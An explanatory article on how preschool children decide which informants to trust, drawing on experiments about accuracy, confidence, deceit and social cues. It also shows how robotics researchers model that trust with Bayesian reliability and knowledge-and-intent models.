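# Robots that learn which people to trust, modeled on young children's selective trust

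## What it means to learn whom to believe

Selective trust is the habit of accepting information from some people more readily than from others. Psychologists have studied it in preschool children for more than two decades, and a few groups of roboticists have tried to give robots the same ability. For example, a father might ask a household robot to fetch his passport before a taxi leaves. He says the passport is in the desk upstairs, but his daughter says it is in the suitcase in the garage. The robot can't see into either place and has time for only one trip.

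An informant is someone who tells or shows a learner something that the learner cannot check at that moment. Testimony is whatever the learner accepts on an informant's word. An informant's reliability is how often their statements turn out to be true, and their intent is whether they are trying to help or to mislead. Reliability depends on knowledge as well as intent, so an informant who wants to help may still be wrong, and one who wants to mislead may know the truth.

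Believing everybody would not help the robot, since the passport cannot be in both places. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children’s interpretation of unfamiliar signals* makes the same point about children. If they believed whatever anyone told them, they could not choose between two informants who disagreed. But experiments show that children tend to prefer the informant who has been accurate before, seems more confident, had a better view of the facts or is kinder.

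Philosophers have long disputed how far a hearer should trust a speaker they have just met, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the main positions. Reductionists, following David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that those reasons cannot themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless something counts against it. Both views have awkward cases. Under reductionism, a traveller seems unable to justify believing a stranger's directions to the hotel, or a three-year-old her parents, because neither has checked enough to have the required reasons. Non-reductionism seems to justify believing an anonymous blogger. Elizabeth Fricker proposes a compromise that applies the reductionist standard to adults but not to small children.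 A robot's designer also has to take a position, if only by default, because the program needs a starting estimate of how reliable people are before it has met them.

### Ignorance, honest error and deceit

Suppose the robot goes upstairs and finds the desk empty. There are at least three possible explanations for the father's wrong answer. He may have been ignorant of where the passport was and guessed. He may have made an honest error, having put it in the desk last week without knowing that his wife has since packed it. Or he may be deceiving the robot, knowing that the passport is in the garage but wanting the robot out of the way. In each case the robot would record one wrong answer, but how much it should trust his next answer depends on which explanation is true.

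The robot should disregard the father's guess because it carries no information, but that is no reason to disregard him tomorrow on a question where he has seen the facts for himself. Young children can make this distinction. *Children's Trust in Previously Inaccurate Informants Who Were Well or Poorly Informed* (Nurmsoo and Robinson, 2009) tested 67 children in nursery and the first year of school. Each child played a game with a puppet in which both had to say which of two toys was in a tunnel. The toys differed only in colour or only in hardness, so feeling the toy didn't help when the difference was colour. With some children, the puppet made three mistakes after the wrong kind of access, such as feeling a toy when the question was about colour. With the others, it made three mistakes despite having the right kind. Then the puppet got the right kind of access and contradicted the child's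 own guess. Of the 35 children who had seen excusable mistakes, 25 believed the puppet on both of two trials, compared with 11 of the 32 who had seen inexcusable ones. The second result was no better than if those children had ignored the puppet and guessed.

Children do not always make this allowance. In an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, a speaker misnamed familiar objects while wearing a blindfold. Children did not excuse her after the blindfold came off, even though they understood why she had been wrong. Nurmsoo and Robinson suggest that children may be more cautious about the names of things, which they will use repeatedly, than about the location of one toy.

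Honest error calls for a different response. The father's statement is out of date, but it is sincere, and the robot can still learn from it where the passport used to be. If someone corrects him, his testimony on the matter becomes as good as anyone's. In *When do children learn from unreliable speakers?*, Robinson and Nurmsoo (2009) compared a puppet whose past mistakes came from false beliefs with one that had erred while fully informed. They concluded from 97 three- to five-year-olds that children take the reasons for errors into account here too.

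Correcting a liar achieves nothing, because the liar already knows the truth. Mascaro and Morin (2014) point out in *Gullible's travel* that lies, unlike mistakes, usually benefit the person who produces them. A learner therefore cannot expect lies to occur at random. Mascaro and Morin also review evidence that no simple outward sign, such as blushing or shifting eyes, reliably marks a lie, and that both laypeople and experts do badly at detecting lies from behavior alone. The polygraph has high rates of both false positives and false negatives, although its promoter once claimed it was almost perfectly accurate.

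A learner can also judge informants by their motives and track records. *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests*, a study named for a people of northern Namibia, describes how children from about the age of five begin to doubt informants who stand to gain from the child's mistake, such as an opponent in a competitive game. A learner that is confident someone is lying can infer the opposite of what they say instead of just ignoring them. If there are two possible hiding places, someone who always lies is as informative as someone who never does, but if there are ten, a lie rules out only one. In either case, it is harder to learn from a liar who sometimes tells the truth.

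A robot that mixes up these explanations can disbelieve someone who is right. If it took the father's honest error for deceit, it would go to the garage the next time he said "upstairs", even if he had since watched his wife put the passport back in the desk.

### Authority

A person's authority to make decisions or instruct the robot is separate from whether that person is right. If the father says "look in the desk first", the robot may have good reason to go upstairs even though it thinks the passport is more likely to be in the garage, and to mention on the way what his daughter said. The daughter may be right about the suitcase but still have no authority to make the robot search her father's desk. Companies that deploy AI assistants rank people by role. Such a ranking settles whose instructions count, but it doesn't establish whose statements are true.

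"Authority" can mean the right to give orders, but philosophers also use "epistemic authority" to mean expertise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of learning that a plant is poison oak, which it seems better to hear from a botanist who studies the plant than from a neighbor who knows a little about plants. Linda Zagzebski argues that an expert's word replaces the hearer's other reasons on the subject. Critics, including Jennifer Lackey, reply that it should only be added to those reasons, since otherwise a person could be justified in believing an otherwise reliable pastor who declares women inferior to men. The critics' position looks safer for a robot. A program that let its owner's statements replace all other evidence would treat the right to give orders as a kind of knowledge, which is worse than overrating an expert.

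Children often encounter both kinds of authority in one person, such as a teacher, who gives instructions and usually knows more than the class. According to *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?*, a study of whether people trust a teacher or the internet, preschoolers tend to side with a teacher over other informants, but the teacher's past behavior also influences them.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

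To tell whether the father was mistaken or lying, the robot would have to represent what he believes separately from what is true. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. It means attributing to other people beliefs, knowledge and intentions that may differ from one's own. Leslie (1994) credits the term to David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who introduced it in 1978.

The standard test is the false-belief task, and its best-known version features two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, but a child who answers from her own knowledge of the marble will say the box. If Sally had watched the move, the right answer would also be the box, and the test could not distinguish a child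 who considers what Sally thinks from one who doesn't. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, adapted the story from an earlier puppet play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. The father with the passport is in Sally's position, because he remembers it being in the desk and did not see it moved.

Children typically begin to pass false-belief tests at around four. In early studies, older preschoolers passed and younger ones systematically erred, but later experimenters found versions that some three-year-olds could pass. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) pooled 178 studies in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* because of these conflicting findings. Other researchers have dropped the spoken question. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes tests in which the child helps someone open a box,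 or watches while the experimenter measures how long the child looks at an unexpected outcome. On such tests, much younger children seem to keep track of beliefs, though Mascaro and Morin note that there is no consensus about what this early ability consists of.

*Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) describes how children who have mastered the false-belief task begin to fail control versions in which the character's belief is true. One explanation is that four-year-olds rely on a shortcut: someone who has seen what happened will act successfully, and someone who has not will get it wrong. With only two containers, the shortcut gives the right answer about Sally without any thought of what she believes. Another explanation is that these children do understand belief, but the oddly easy control question confuses them. The difference matters for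 trust because a learner with only the shortcut could discount ignorant people but could not represent a well-informed person who says what she knows to be false.

### Robots built from theories of childhood

Developmental robotics models a robot's abilities on the way children acquire theirs. A roboticist turns a theory from developmental psychology into a program and runs it on a robot, which may then do something useful. The work can also help psychologists test the theory. Writing the program exposes gaps in the theory, because a program has to spell out every step, and researchers can compare the robot's behavior with that of the children the theory was meant to explain. If the two match, the proposed mechanism is sufficient to produce the behavior. A match is weaker evidence that children use that mechanism, since a different program might produce the same choices.

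Most research on trust between people and robots examines when people trust robots. In *Would a robot trust you?*, Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019) studied the less examined case of a robot trusting a person, who may or may not deserve it. They define trust as a willingness to rely on another party's actions without controlling them. For example, when a robot and a person carry furniture together, each depends on the other, and either can fail. The researchers gave a humanoid robot a model of its informants' beliefs and tested it with a hidden-sticker game that psychologists had designed for preschoolers.

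### Updating an estimate of reliability

These models usually represent trust as a probability and update it with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising an estimate given new evidence. The rule uses the evidence to turn a prior (the probability before the evidence) into a posterior (the probability after it).

Take an informant who is equally likely to be one of two types. A reliable informant gives the right answer 90% of the time. A guesser, choosing between two places, is right 50% of the time. The prior for "reliable" is therefore 0.5. The informant now gives one answer, and it proves correct. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior of each type by the chance that this type would have answered correctly, and then divides by the total:

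P(reliable | correct) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 0.64

That posterior becomes the prior for the next answer. After two correct answers the probability of "reliable" is 0.76, and after three it is 0.85.

Mistakes weigh more than successes in this example because reliable people, on these assumptions, rarely err. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that a person is reliable by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, while each wrong one multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A single error after three correct answers lowers the probability from 0.85 to 0.54, almost back to where it started.

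The same arithmetic applies to the passport. Suppose the daughter has given the robot three correct answers and the father, newly home from abroad, hasn't given any answers yet. Averaging over the two types gives a 0.84 chance that her next answer is right and a 0.70 chance that his is. Assume also that the passport is in either the desk or the suitcase, that both were equally likely beforehand, and that the two informants err independently. The probability that it is in the suitcase is then about 0.69, so the robot should try the garage, but without much confidence.

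So far the calculation uses only the record of right and wrong answers. For the puppet in the tunnel game, three mistakes would put the probability of "reliable" below 0.01. The children who excused the puppet considered what it had been able to perceive, and the model can include this too. A reliable informant who has only felt a toy will be right about its color half the time, the same as a guesser, so mistakes about the color don't change the odds that the informant is reliable.

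To represent deceit, the model needs a third type of informant, say one who gives the right answer only 10% of the time. If all three types start out equally likely, three wrong answers in a row make this type 85% likely, so the robot does best to search the place the informant did not indicate. But a sincere person who always confuses left and right would produce the same record. To tell the two apart, the model also needs a variable for what the informant believes, and Vinanzi and colleagues included one in their robot for this purpose.

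## Experiments on how young children choose whom to believe

The sticker game that Vinanzi and colleagues gave their robot comes from a line of experiments with preschool children. Most of these experiments follow the same plan. In the first phase, which psychologists call familiarization, the child watches two informants answer questions about things she already knows, so she can tell who is right. The informants then disagree about something she doesn't know, and the experimenter records whose answer she accepts.

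Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, tested 119 children in three experiments. In one, 3- and 4-year-olds watched a film in which two adults named three familiar objects, such as a ball or a cup, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. The experimenter asked the child which speaker was not very good at answering questions. Each speaker then gave a different made-up name for an object the child had never seen, and the child had to say what it was called.

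Patacchiola (2018), in *A developmental model of trust in humanoid robots*, reports children's scores alongside those of a robot he gave the same test. The 4-year-olds identified the bad speaker 83% of the time and the 3-year-olds 74%, against 50% for guessing. Over three new objects, the 4-year-olds adopted the good speaker's word 2.11 times on average, while the 3-year-olds did so 1.19 times, no better than the 1.5 expected from guessing. The younger children had noticed who was wrong but did not use this knowledge when learning a word. The groups were small (21 three-year-olds and 18 four-year-olds), so the figures are rough.

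In another of Koenig and Harris's experiments, the unhelpful speaker admitted that she didn't know what the objects were called. This time both age groups preferred the speaker who knew, even though the three-year-olds had not discounted a speaker who was always wrong.

### Degrees of accuracy

In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) varied how often each speaker erred, because hardly anyone outside the laboratory is always right or always wrong. The first experiment had 41 children from a child-care center in Buffalo, New York, and the second had 57 from around Cambridge, Massachusetts. The children watched two women in different colored shirts name four familiar objects. The better speaker named three or four of them correctly, and the worse speaker one or none. The women then gave conflicting made-up names to four objects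 that few children would recognize, such as a toilet flapper and a cocktail strainer.

The table shows how often children accepted the name that the more accurate speaker gave a new object. An asterisk marks results reliably better than guessing.

| Share of familiar objects each speaker named correctly | 3-year-olds | 4-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% against 0% | 67%* | 88%* |
| 100% against 25% | 68%* | 80%* |
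| 75% against 0%, first experiment | 50% | 80%* |
| 75% against 0%, second experiment | 55% | 69%* |
| 75% against 25% | 51% | 62%* |

When one speaker was always right and the other always wrong, the 3-year-olds in Pasquini and colleagues' experiment did better than those in Koenig and Harris's. Pasquini and colleagues had made the speakers easier to tell apart. The women stayed in the same seats, the experimenter referred to each by the color of her shirt, and the children saw four familiar objects instead of three. The 3-year-olds in the earlier experiment may therefore have failed partly because they had trouble keeping track of who had said what.

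But the 3-year-olds had no preference once both speakers had made a mistake, even if one had made a single mistake and the other had been wrong every time. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that children of this age trust everyone at first and stop trusting anyone who errs. When the experimenter asked which of two such speakers was not very good, some of the younger children objected because they thought neither was very good. However, 3-year-olds could say who had been better when the speakers were 75% and 25% accurate, which doesn't fit this account, and the researchers had no explanation for it.

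If reliable people are right 90% of the time, as in the earlier Bayesian example, a speaker with three right answers out of four has a 54% chance of being reliable, and a speaker with none has about a 0.2% chance. If reliable people were right 100% of the time, one mistake would rule out either speaker, and the learner would have no reason to prefer one of them. The 3-year-olds' choices resemble those of a learner who makes this stricter assumption.

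Four-year-olds preferred the more accurate speaker in every condition. They may have counted each speaker's mistakes or tracked the proportion of answers that were wrong. Both methods lead to the same choice when each speaker answers four questions, so Pasquini and colleagues proposed a test in which one speaker would answer four of eight questions correctly and the other would answer all four of hers incorrectly. Each would make four mistakes, so a child who counts mistakes should have no preference, while a child who tracks proportions should choose the first speaker.

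Pasquini and colleagues also gave the children in the first experiment a false-belief test. Each child opened a crayon box and found birthday candles inside. The experimenter closed the box and asked what the child had first thought was in it, and what a friend and a toy rabbit who had not looked inside would think. The 3-year-olds answered 21% of these questions correctly and the 4-year-olds 53%. After controlling for age, the researchers found that the scores did not predict whom children trusted. Eighteen children got every question wrong, but they still favored the accurate speaker when she had a perfect record. The test was unusually hard, however. Most 4-year-olds pass such tests, but the 4-year-olds in this study did no better than chance. Pasquini and colleagues also cite another group that found a relationship between trust and false-belief scores.

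Corriveau and Harris (2009) found that children as young as three still preferred an accurate speaker up to a week after the testing session, even if nobody had asked them who had been accurate.

### Familiar teachers, majorities and other social cues

Children usually know the people who teach them, and they might keep trusting someone they know well even after that person makes a few mistakes. In *Choosing your informant*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) tested this with 61 children aged three to five. In the first of two experiments, 41 children from two sites of a preschool in Buffalo watched films of a teacher from each site. Children knew only the teacher from their own site, so a general preference for one woman could not explain the results.

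At first, the 3-, 4- and 5-year-olds all preferred their own teacher's names for new objects to another teacher's. The children then watched both teachers name a spoon, a bottle, a brush and a doll. For half the children, their own teacher was always right and the other teacher always wrong, and for the rest it was the other way round. When the teachers then named more new objects, the 3-year-olds still favored their own teacher, almost regardless of which teacher had been right. The 4-year-olds favored their own teacher more strongly than before if she had been right, but had no preference if she had been wrong. Her mistakes reduced children's trust in her most among the 5-year-olds.

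The 3-year-olds had noticed the mistakes. When their own teacher called a spoon a duck, they all still called it a spoon. Teachers' ratings of their closeness and conflict with each child did not predict whose information the children sought.

The 5-year-olds gave recent evidence more weight than the younger children did, but the experiment can't show how much weight they should have given it, so they weren't necessarily wiser. A child who has heard her teacher name things correctly for months has good reason to think that four absurd mistakes in a film are out of character. But a child who ignored every mistake by a familiar person could never find out that the person was unreliable on some subject.

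Age is another cue that a track record can override. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment by Jaswal and Neely in which children at first trusted adults over other children, but reversed that preference after a child proved better informed than an adult.

Children can also judge informants by whether other people agree with them. In *Going With the Flow*, Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris (2009) showed 3- and 4-year-olds a group of people indicating which object an unfamiliar word referred to. In one experiment three of the four people chose the same object, and in another two of the three did. The children sided with the majority. Everyone then left except the dissenter and one member of the majority, and the two disagreed about the names of other objects. The children still mistrusted the dissenter.

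Siding with a majority makes sense if its members reached their answers independently. Three people who are each more often right than wrong are better evidence than one. But if two of them copied the third, their agreement adds no evidence, and the children had no way to tell whether this had happened.

The effect of a majority can also depend on who belongs to it. Chen, Corriveau and Harris (2012) showed children a group of people of a different race who agreed on an answer, and one person who dissented. The children at first preferred the group's answer, but this preference disappeared when only one member of the group remained with the dissenter.

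Accent also affects whom children believe. Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris (2013) had 61 children aged three to five listen to two English speakers, one with a native accent and one with a foreign accent. At first, all three age groups preferred the native speaker's names for new objects. After one speaker had named familiar objects correctly and the other had named them incorrectly, 4- and 5-year-olds tended to follow the accurate speaker whatever her accent, but 3-year-olds did not. The experiment with familiar teachers showed much the same change with age.

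Children generally give more weight to a person's record of accuracy than to other cues, but some social cues may be exceptions. Landrum, Mills and Johnston (2013) found that preschoolers tended to trust people described as nice over people described as having relevant expertise. Attractiveness, studied by Bascandziev and Harris, may be another exception.

Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020) combined the results of many experiments with children aged three to six in three meta-analyses. They found medium-to-large preferences both for knowledgeable informants and for informants with positive social characteristics. When the more knowledgeable informant was less socially appealing, 3-year-olds showed no consistent preference, while 4- to 6-year-olds favored knowledge. The pooled results make it unlikely that the change around age four is due to the particular films one laboratory used. These results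 are averages, however, and a particular social cue can still mislead older children.

### Informants who mean to mislead

In the naming experiments, the inaccurate speaker makes mistakes for no apparent reason. Other psychologists have told children that an informant is malicious or a liar, or have let them watch the informant deceive someone.

*The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) reports three studies with 3- to 5-year-olds. Even the youngest preferred to believe a kind informant over a malicious one. But children did not understand until the age of four that a statement was false when it came from someone described as a liar. In the remaining study, the experimenter said the informant wanted to deceive the child but did not call it a liar. Children began to recognize its lies at around four and continued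 to improve over the next two years.

Mascaro and Sperber conclude that these are separate abilities. A child may avoid a nasty informant when a nice one is available, yet believe the nasty one when there is nobody else to ask.

Vanderbilt, Liu and Heyman (2011) tested 90 children aged three to five with a hidden-sticker game. New America's *How do Young Children Develop Trust and Distrust?* describes the set-up. The children had to find which of two boxes contained stickers. First they watched videos of an adult advising other adults playing the same game. A helper pointed to the right box, and a tricker pointed to the wrong one. Each informant seemed pleased with the result, so a tricker's bad advice did not look like a mistake. The children then received advice themselves.

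The 3-year-olds tended to accept all the advice, whether from a helper or a tricker. The 4-year-olds were more skeptical but no more likely to follow a helper than a tricker, even though they could tell the two apart when the experimenter asked about them. Only the 5-year-olds systematically preferred the helpers' advice.

The 4-year-olds' skepticism did them little good, because rejecting advice leads to the sticker only when the advice comes from a tricker. A child who doubts helpers and trickers equally has learned that advice can be false but does not use this to decide whom to doubt. Koenig and Harris's 3-year-olds similarly could identify the bad speaker but did not use this when learning a word. With deliberate trickers, children seem to become able to act on what they know about a bad informant about a year later.

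Children who were better at inferring what other people think were also more selective about whose advice they took. Pasquini and colleagues found no such relationship when speakers misnamed objects. Children may use theory of mind to recognize a deceiver but not to avoid an inaccurate speaker, though a correlation does not show whether one ability produces the other.

The same three researchers later tested the effect of an informant's intentions separately from the results of the advice. Children trusted an informant less if the informant had tried to trick other people, even when the advice turned out well. A record of right and wrong answers would not show such an attempt, because someone can try to lie and accidentally tell the truth.

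Children may also have to infer an informant's motives from the situation. Stengelin, Grueneisen and Tomasello (2018), in *Why should I trust you?*, gave 5- and 7-year-olds a partner who either shared their interests or competed with them. At both ages, children were more likely to mistrust the competitor, but many, even at seven, believed the competitor the first time. Being misled once had more effect than a visible reason to lie. Almost all the children mistrusted a partner on the trial after that partner had misled them, even if the partner shared their interests and had nothing to gain from misleading them.

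### Spoken claims and confident speakers

Younger children can be much slower to learn from being misled, especially if the misleading information is spoken. The University of Virginia describes an experiment that Jaswal, Croft, Setia and Cole published in 2010. An adult hid a sticker under a red cup. She told some 3-year-olds that it was under the yellow cup, and for others she silently put an arrow on the yellow cup. The children could search under one cup and keep the sticker if they found it. The game was then repeated.

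Both groups began by searching in the wrong place. The children who saw the arrow soon learned to look under the other cup, but those who heard the false claim kept believing it. In *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, Mou, Mu and colleagues (2025) review earlier research in which 3-year-olds kept following false information about a hidden object even after eight misleading trials, though getting no sticker eight times is plenty of evidence that something is wrong.

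Pointing can have a similar effect. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* describes an experiment by Couillard and Woodward in which an adult indicated an empty bowl ten times. Three-year-olds were more likely to keep searching there when she pointed at it than when she placed a marker on it.

*The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* suggests that children who have been misled might either lose trust in the informant or keep trusting her and revise their view of what her signal means. For instance, a child could decide that a marker shows which bowl is empty, and then find the sticker without becoming suspicious of anybody. It is much harder to decide that "under the yellow cup" means under the red one. The results therefore don't necessarily show that children trust speech and pointing more than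 arrows and markers.

How sure a speaker seems also influences whom children believe. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, showed 96 four- and five-year-olds videos of two women talking about animals. One woman spoke confidently and the other hesitated, shrugged and said "I guess". Half the children knew nothing else about the women. When the women disagreed about unfamiliar animals, such as a lanternfish, these children sided with the confident woman on 59% of trials, reliably more than half.

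The other children had first heard both women talk about familiar animals, and the hesitant woman was always right. For example, she said that whales live in the water, while the confident woman said that they live in the ground. These children sided with the confident woman on only 41% of later trials. The older half, who were at least about five years and two months old, did so on 32%. The younger half chose each woman almost equally often.

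Forgetting does not seem to explain the younger children's indecision. Of the 48 children who heard both women talk about familiar animals, 35 could say afterwards who had been right, and those who could not were spread fairly evenly across the two age groups. The younger children may not have known which cue was more reliable, or they may have known but found the confident manner hard to resist. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. The effects were modest, and the children liked one set of answers better than the other, regardless of who gave them.

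A more demanding test is whether children notice how well a speaker's confidence matches her knowledge. A well-calibrated speaker sounds sure only when she is right, so her confidence is informative. Birch, Severson and Baimel (2020) studied calibration in 662 children aged three to twelve. By around four, children preferred a speaker whose confidence had been justified to one whose confidence had not. But even 7- and 8-year-olds did not distinguish between people who hesitated for good reason and those who hesitated although they knew the answer. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 5- and 6-year-olds believed a witness who was always confident over one who had hesitated when she was wrong. Adults preferred the witness who had hesitated, unless they had to do another mental task at the same time.

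### Informative puppets and well-informed strangers

Children cannot use a track record to judge someone they have just met, or someone speaking on a subject where they cannot check the answers. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* (Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro, 2026) suggests that they then judge informants by how much information they give. The first study had 225 children aged about four to eleven from Paris and the surrounding area. In the main condition, two animal puppets explained made-up words. One puppet said things like "a dibleur is a dibleur", which is certainly true but uninformative. The other said that a dibleur is a bird, which might have been false.

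As expected, children who wanted to know what a dibleur was preferred the answer with some content. The puppets then gave conflicting but equally informative names for new objects, and the children still preferred the puppet that had been informative earlier. Of 114 children asked which puppet was best at explaining things, 98 chose that one. The preference appeared on some measures at age four and on all of them by age five.

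In a control condition, the puppets talked about familiar things. One said that a shoe is a shoe, and the other said something obviously false, such as that a bird is a shoe. This time the children preferred the puppet that stated the obvious. They had favored the more informative puppet only when they could not tell that its information was wrong.

A second study, with 159 children, compared speakers who gave different amounts of information. Children thought that a speaker who called dibleurs "birds with a very long yellow beak" knew more about them than one who just called them birds. The amount of detail influenced them less if the two speakers contradicted each other. Children also tended to discount obvious details. They thought that a speaker who said dibleurs are birds with eyes and a beak knew less than one who mentioned the long yellow beak.

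Knowledgeable people can often say more, so the amount of detail an informant gives is a reasonable guide when nothing else is available. But each added detail could be false, and an informant who invents details would seem knowledgeable to these children until they had some way to check.

A person who gives correct information can also mislead children. Mou and colleagues, working in a Chinese kindergarten, tested whether 3- to 6-year-olds would leave a room with a stranger. An assistant who was playing with the child left the room to answer her phone. A minute later a stranger came in, played with the child and claimed to know the child's parents. The stranger gave the parents' correct names to some children and wrong names to others, then invited the child to a car outside to get a gift. A woman played the stranger in one experiment and a man in the other, with 60 children in each. The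 next day, the children had a safety lesson based on the scene.

The table shows how many children agreed to leave.

| Stranger | Ages 3–4, correct names | Ages 3–4, wrong names | Ages 5–6, correct names | Ages 5–6, wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 11 of 16 | 8 of 14 | 7 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Man | 7 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

For the 3- and 4-year-olds, correct names made no clear difference. More of them left with the man when he got the names wrong. The older children were much more cautious when the woman got the names wrong, but almost half went with her when she got them right. They had checked what she said against what they knew, which works well in the naming experiments. It was a poor check here because anyone can find out a parent's name, and knowing it is no evidence of a stranger's intentions.

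Mou and colleagues also conclude that children trust a female stranger more than a male one, but their data give little support for this, since 27 of 60 children left with the woman and 23 of 60 with the man. The evidence about safety education is more striking, because almost every child who refused to go had learned not to leave with strangers, according to the child and to the parents and teachers. Most of those who left with the man had not. But the researchers did not assign children to safety lessons at random, so age or parents' caution could account for some of the difference.

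### What a choice between two speakers can show

Most of these experiments force the child to choose between two informants. This is a sensitive way to detect a preference, but it doesn't measure how much the child believes either of them. A child who accepts the better speaker's word may still think it is probably wrong, or might also have believed the worse speaker if nobody had contradicted that speaker.

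Experiments with a single informant suggest that young children often follow an unreliable person. Mou and colleagues cite research in which 2-year-olds kept following such a person's hints even when the hints conflicted with what the children had experienced themselves. Yet when two sources disagree, even 18-month-olds can prefer the reliable one. Children therefore prefer better information well before they can refuse bad information. The naming experiments do not show that 4-year-olds resist false testimony in general.

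The averages also don't show how individual children differ. When 4-year-olds accept the better speaker's name for an object 62% of the time, most of them may have a weak preference, or a few may choose her every time while the rest guess. A robot that chose her 62% of the time would match the average even if no child behaved that way.

When an adult calls a brush a plate, a child may think the adult is joking, lying or confused. Pasquini and colleagues think children are unlikely to see the mistakes as jokes, because their mistrust can last for a week. They also doubt that children take the mistakes for lies, since children's understanding of lies changes a great deal between ages three and four while their pattern of trust stays similar. These arguments are indirect, and a child's choice of a name shows only which person she preferred.

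The experiments are also brief and simple. Informants usually give four answers or fewer during familiarization, their accuracy stays constant, and a child who chooses wrongly loses at most a sticker. At home, the same person may be right about food but wrong about dinosaurs, and may be joking at one moment and serious later. The experiment with strangers tested a decision closer to one that matters, and its older participants acted on weaker evidence than a child would ideally require. Success in a naming game may therefore not carry over to such decisions.

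Most of the experiments described here took place in North America, with some in France and China, so children elsewhere may pass them at different ages. Most of this research also uses adults as informants, although preschoolers get information from other children too. *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests* reports on children in Namibia who dealt with other children. They also doubted rivals, which suggests that such mistrust is not confined to the settings psychologists usually study. But they did not deceive those rivals in turn. Psychologists had expected mistrust and deception to develop together, because a child who suspects a rival of lying must already understand why someone would lie.

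## Whether children reason about informants' minds or follow simpler cues

A child who accepts the accurate speaker's name for a new object may have worked out what each speaker knows and intends, or she may just have a better feeling about the woman who called a ball a ball. Both would lead to the same choice. In *Epistemic trust*, Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012) built a mathematical model of the first possibility to compare its predictions with children's choices.

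### A model of knowledge and intent

The learner in this model receives a label from an informant, which may be a name for an object or a point at a box. From the label, the learner infers three things together: the true state of the world *s* (the right name or the right box), whether the informant is knowledgeable (*k*), and whether the informant is helpful (*h*). Bayes' rule gives:

P(s, k, h | label) ∝ P(label | s, k, h) × P(s) × P(k) × P(h)

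The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner works out the right-hand side for every combination of *s*, *k* and *h*, then scales the results so they add up to 1. Multiplying the three priors assumes that *s*, *k* and *h* are independent, and therefore that knowledgeable people are no more likely to be helpful than ignorant ones.

This formula covers both phases of the usual experiment. During familiarization, the child already knows that the object is a ball, so P(s) is 1 for "ball" and she learns only about the informant from the label. When the object is new and has *n* possible names, each name starts with a probability of 1/n, and she learns about both the object and the informant from the label.

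Theory of mind enters through a hidden step, the informant's belief *b*:

P(label | s, k, h) = Σ P(label | b, h) × P(b | s, k), summed over every possible belief *b*

Knowledge affects only what the informant believes. A knowledgeable informant believes the truth, and an ignorant one believes one of the *n* possibilities at random. Helpfulness affects only what the informant does with that belief:

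P(label | b, h) ∝ P(b | label, h)^h, where *h* is 1 for a helpful informant and −1 for an unhelpful one

A helpful informant therefore favors labels that would lead the learner to share her belief, and an unhelpful one favors labels that would not. This definition is circular, because the informant's choice depends on what the learner will infer, which depends on how the informant chooses. Shafto and colleagues solve it numerically and find that helpful informants usually say what they believe, while unhelpful ones usually say something else. In *Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust*, Eaves and Shafto (2016) later changed the model so that helpful informants always say what they believe and unhelpful ones never do.

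With that change, the four combinations of knowledge and helpfulness produce only three kinds of behavior. A helpful expert is always right and a hostile expert is always wrong. An ignorant informant, whether helpful or hostile, is right as often as someone guessing, because a hostile person with a false belief may accidentally steer the learner to the truth.

### One wrong answer, two sets of expectations

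Suppose a sticker is in one of two boxes, and the informant points to the wrong one. The table compares two learners who have the same prior for knowledge, 0.6, but different priors for helpfulness, 0.6 and 0.9.

| Informant | Chance of a wrong answer | Prior (helpfulness 0.6) | After one wrong answer | Prior (helpfulness 0.9) | After one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful expert | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 |
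| Hostile expert | 1 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Ignorant | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

After one wrong answer, the first learner calculates the probability that the informant is a hostile expert as 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.40 × 0.5), or 0.55. The second learner concludes from the same mistake that the informant probably doesn't know the answer. It needs three wrong answers in a row to become as suspicious as the first learner is after one.

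The distinction matters when the informant gives more advice. A guesser's advice is useless, but with only two boxes, the learner can find the sticker every time by doing the opposite of what a hostile expert says. After one wrong answer, the first learner should expect to find the sticker in the box the informant doesn't recommend 77% of the time, and the second learner 62%.

More boxes would make a liar less useful and also harder to recognize. With four boxes, a guesser would be wrong three times out of four, so one wrong answer would raise the first learner's probability that the informant is hostile to only 0.44.

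### How well the model fits

Shafto and colleagues chose the priors of 0.6 by trying every pair in steps of 0.1 and keeping the pair that best fit four-year-olds' choices in two experiments, one with speakers of varying accuracy and one with a majority and a dissenter. They then added the experiments with familiar teachers and with a puppet described as a liar. Over all four sets of results, the correlation between the model's predictions and the children's choices was 0.82.

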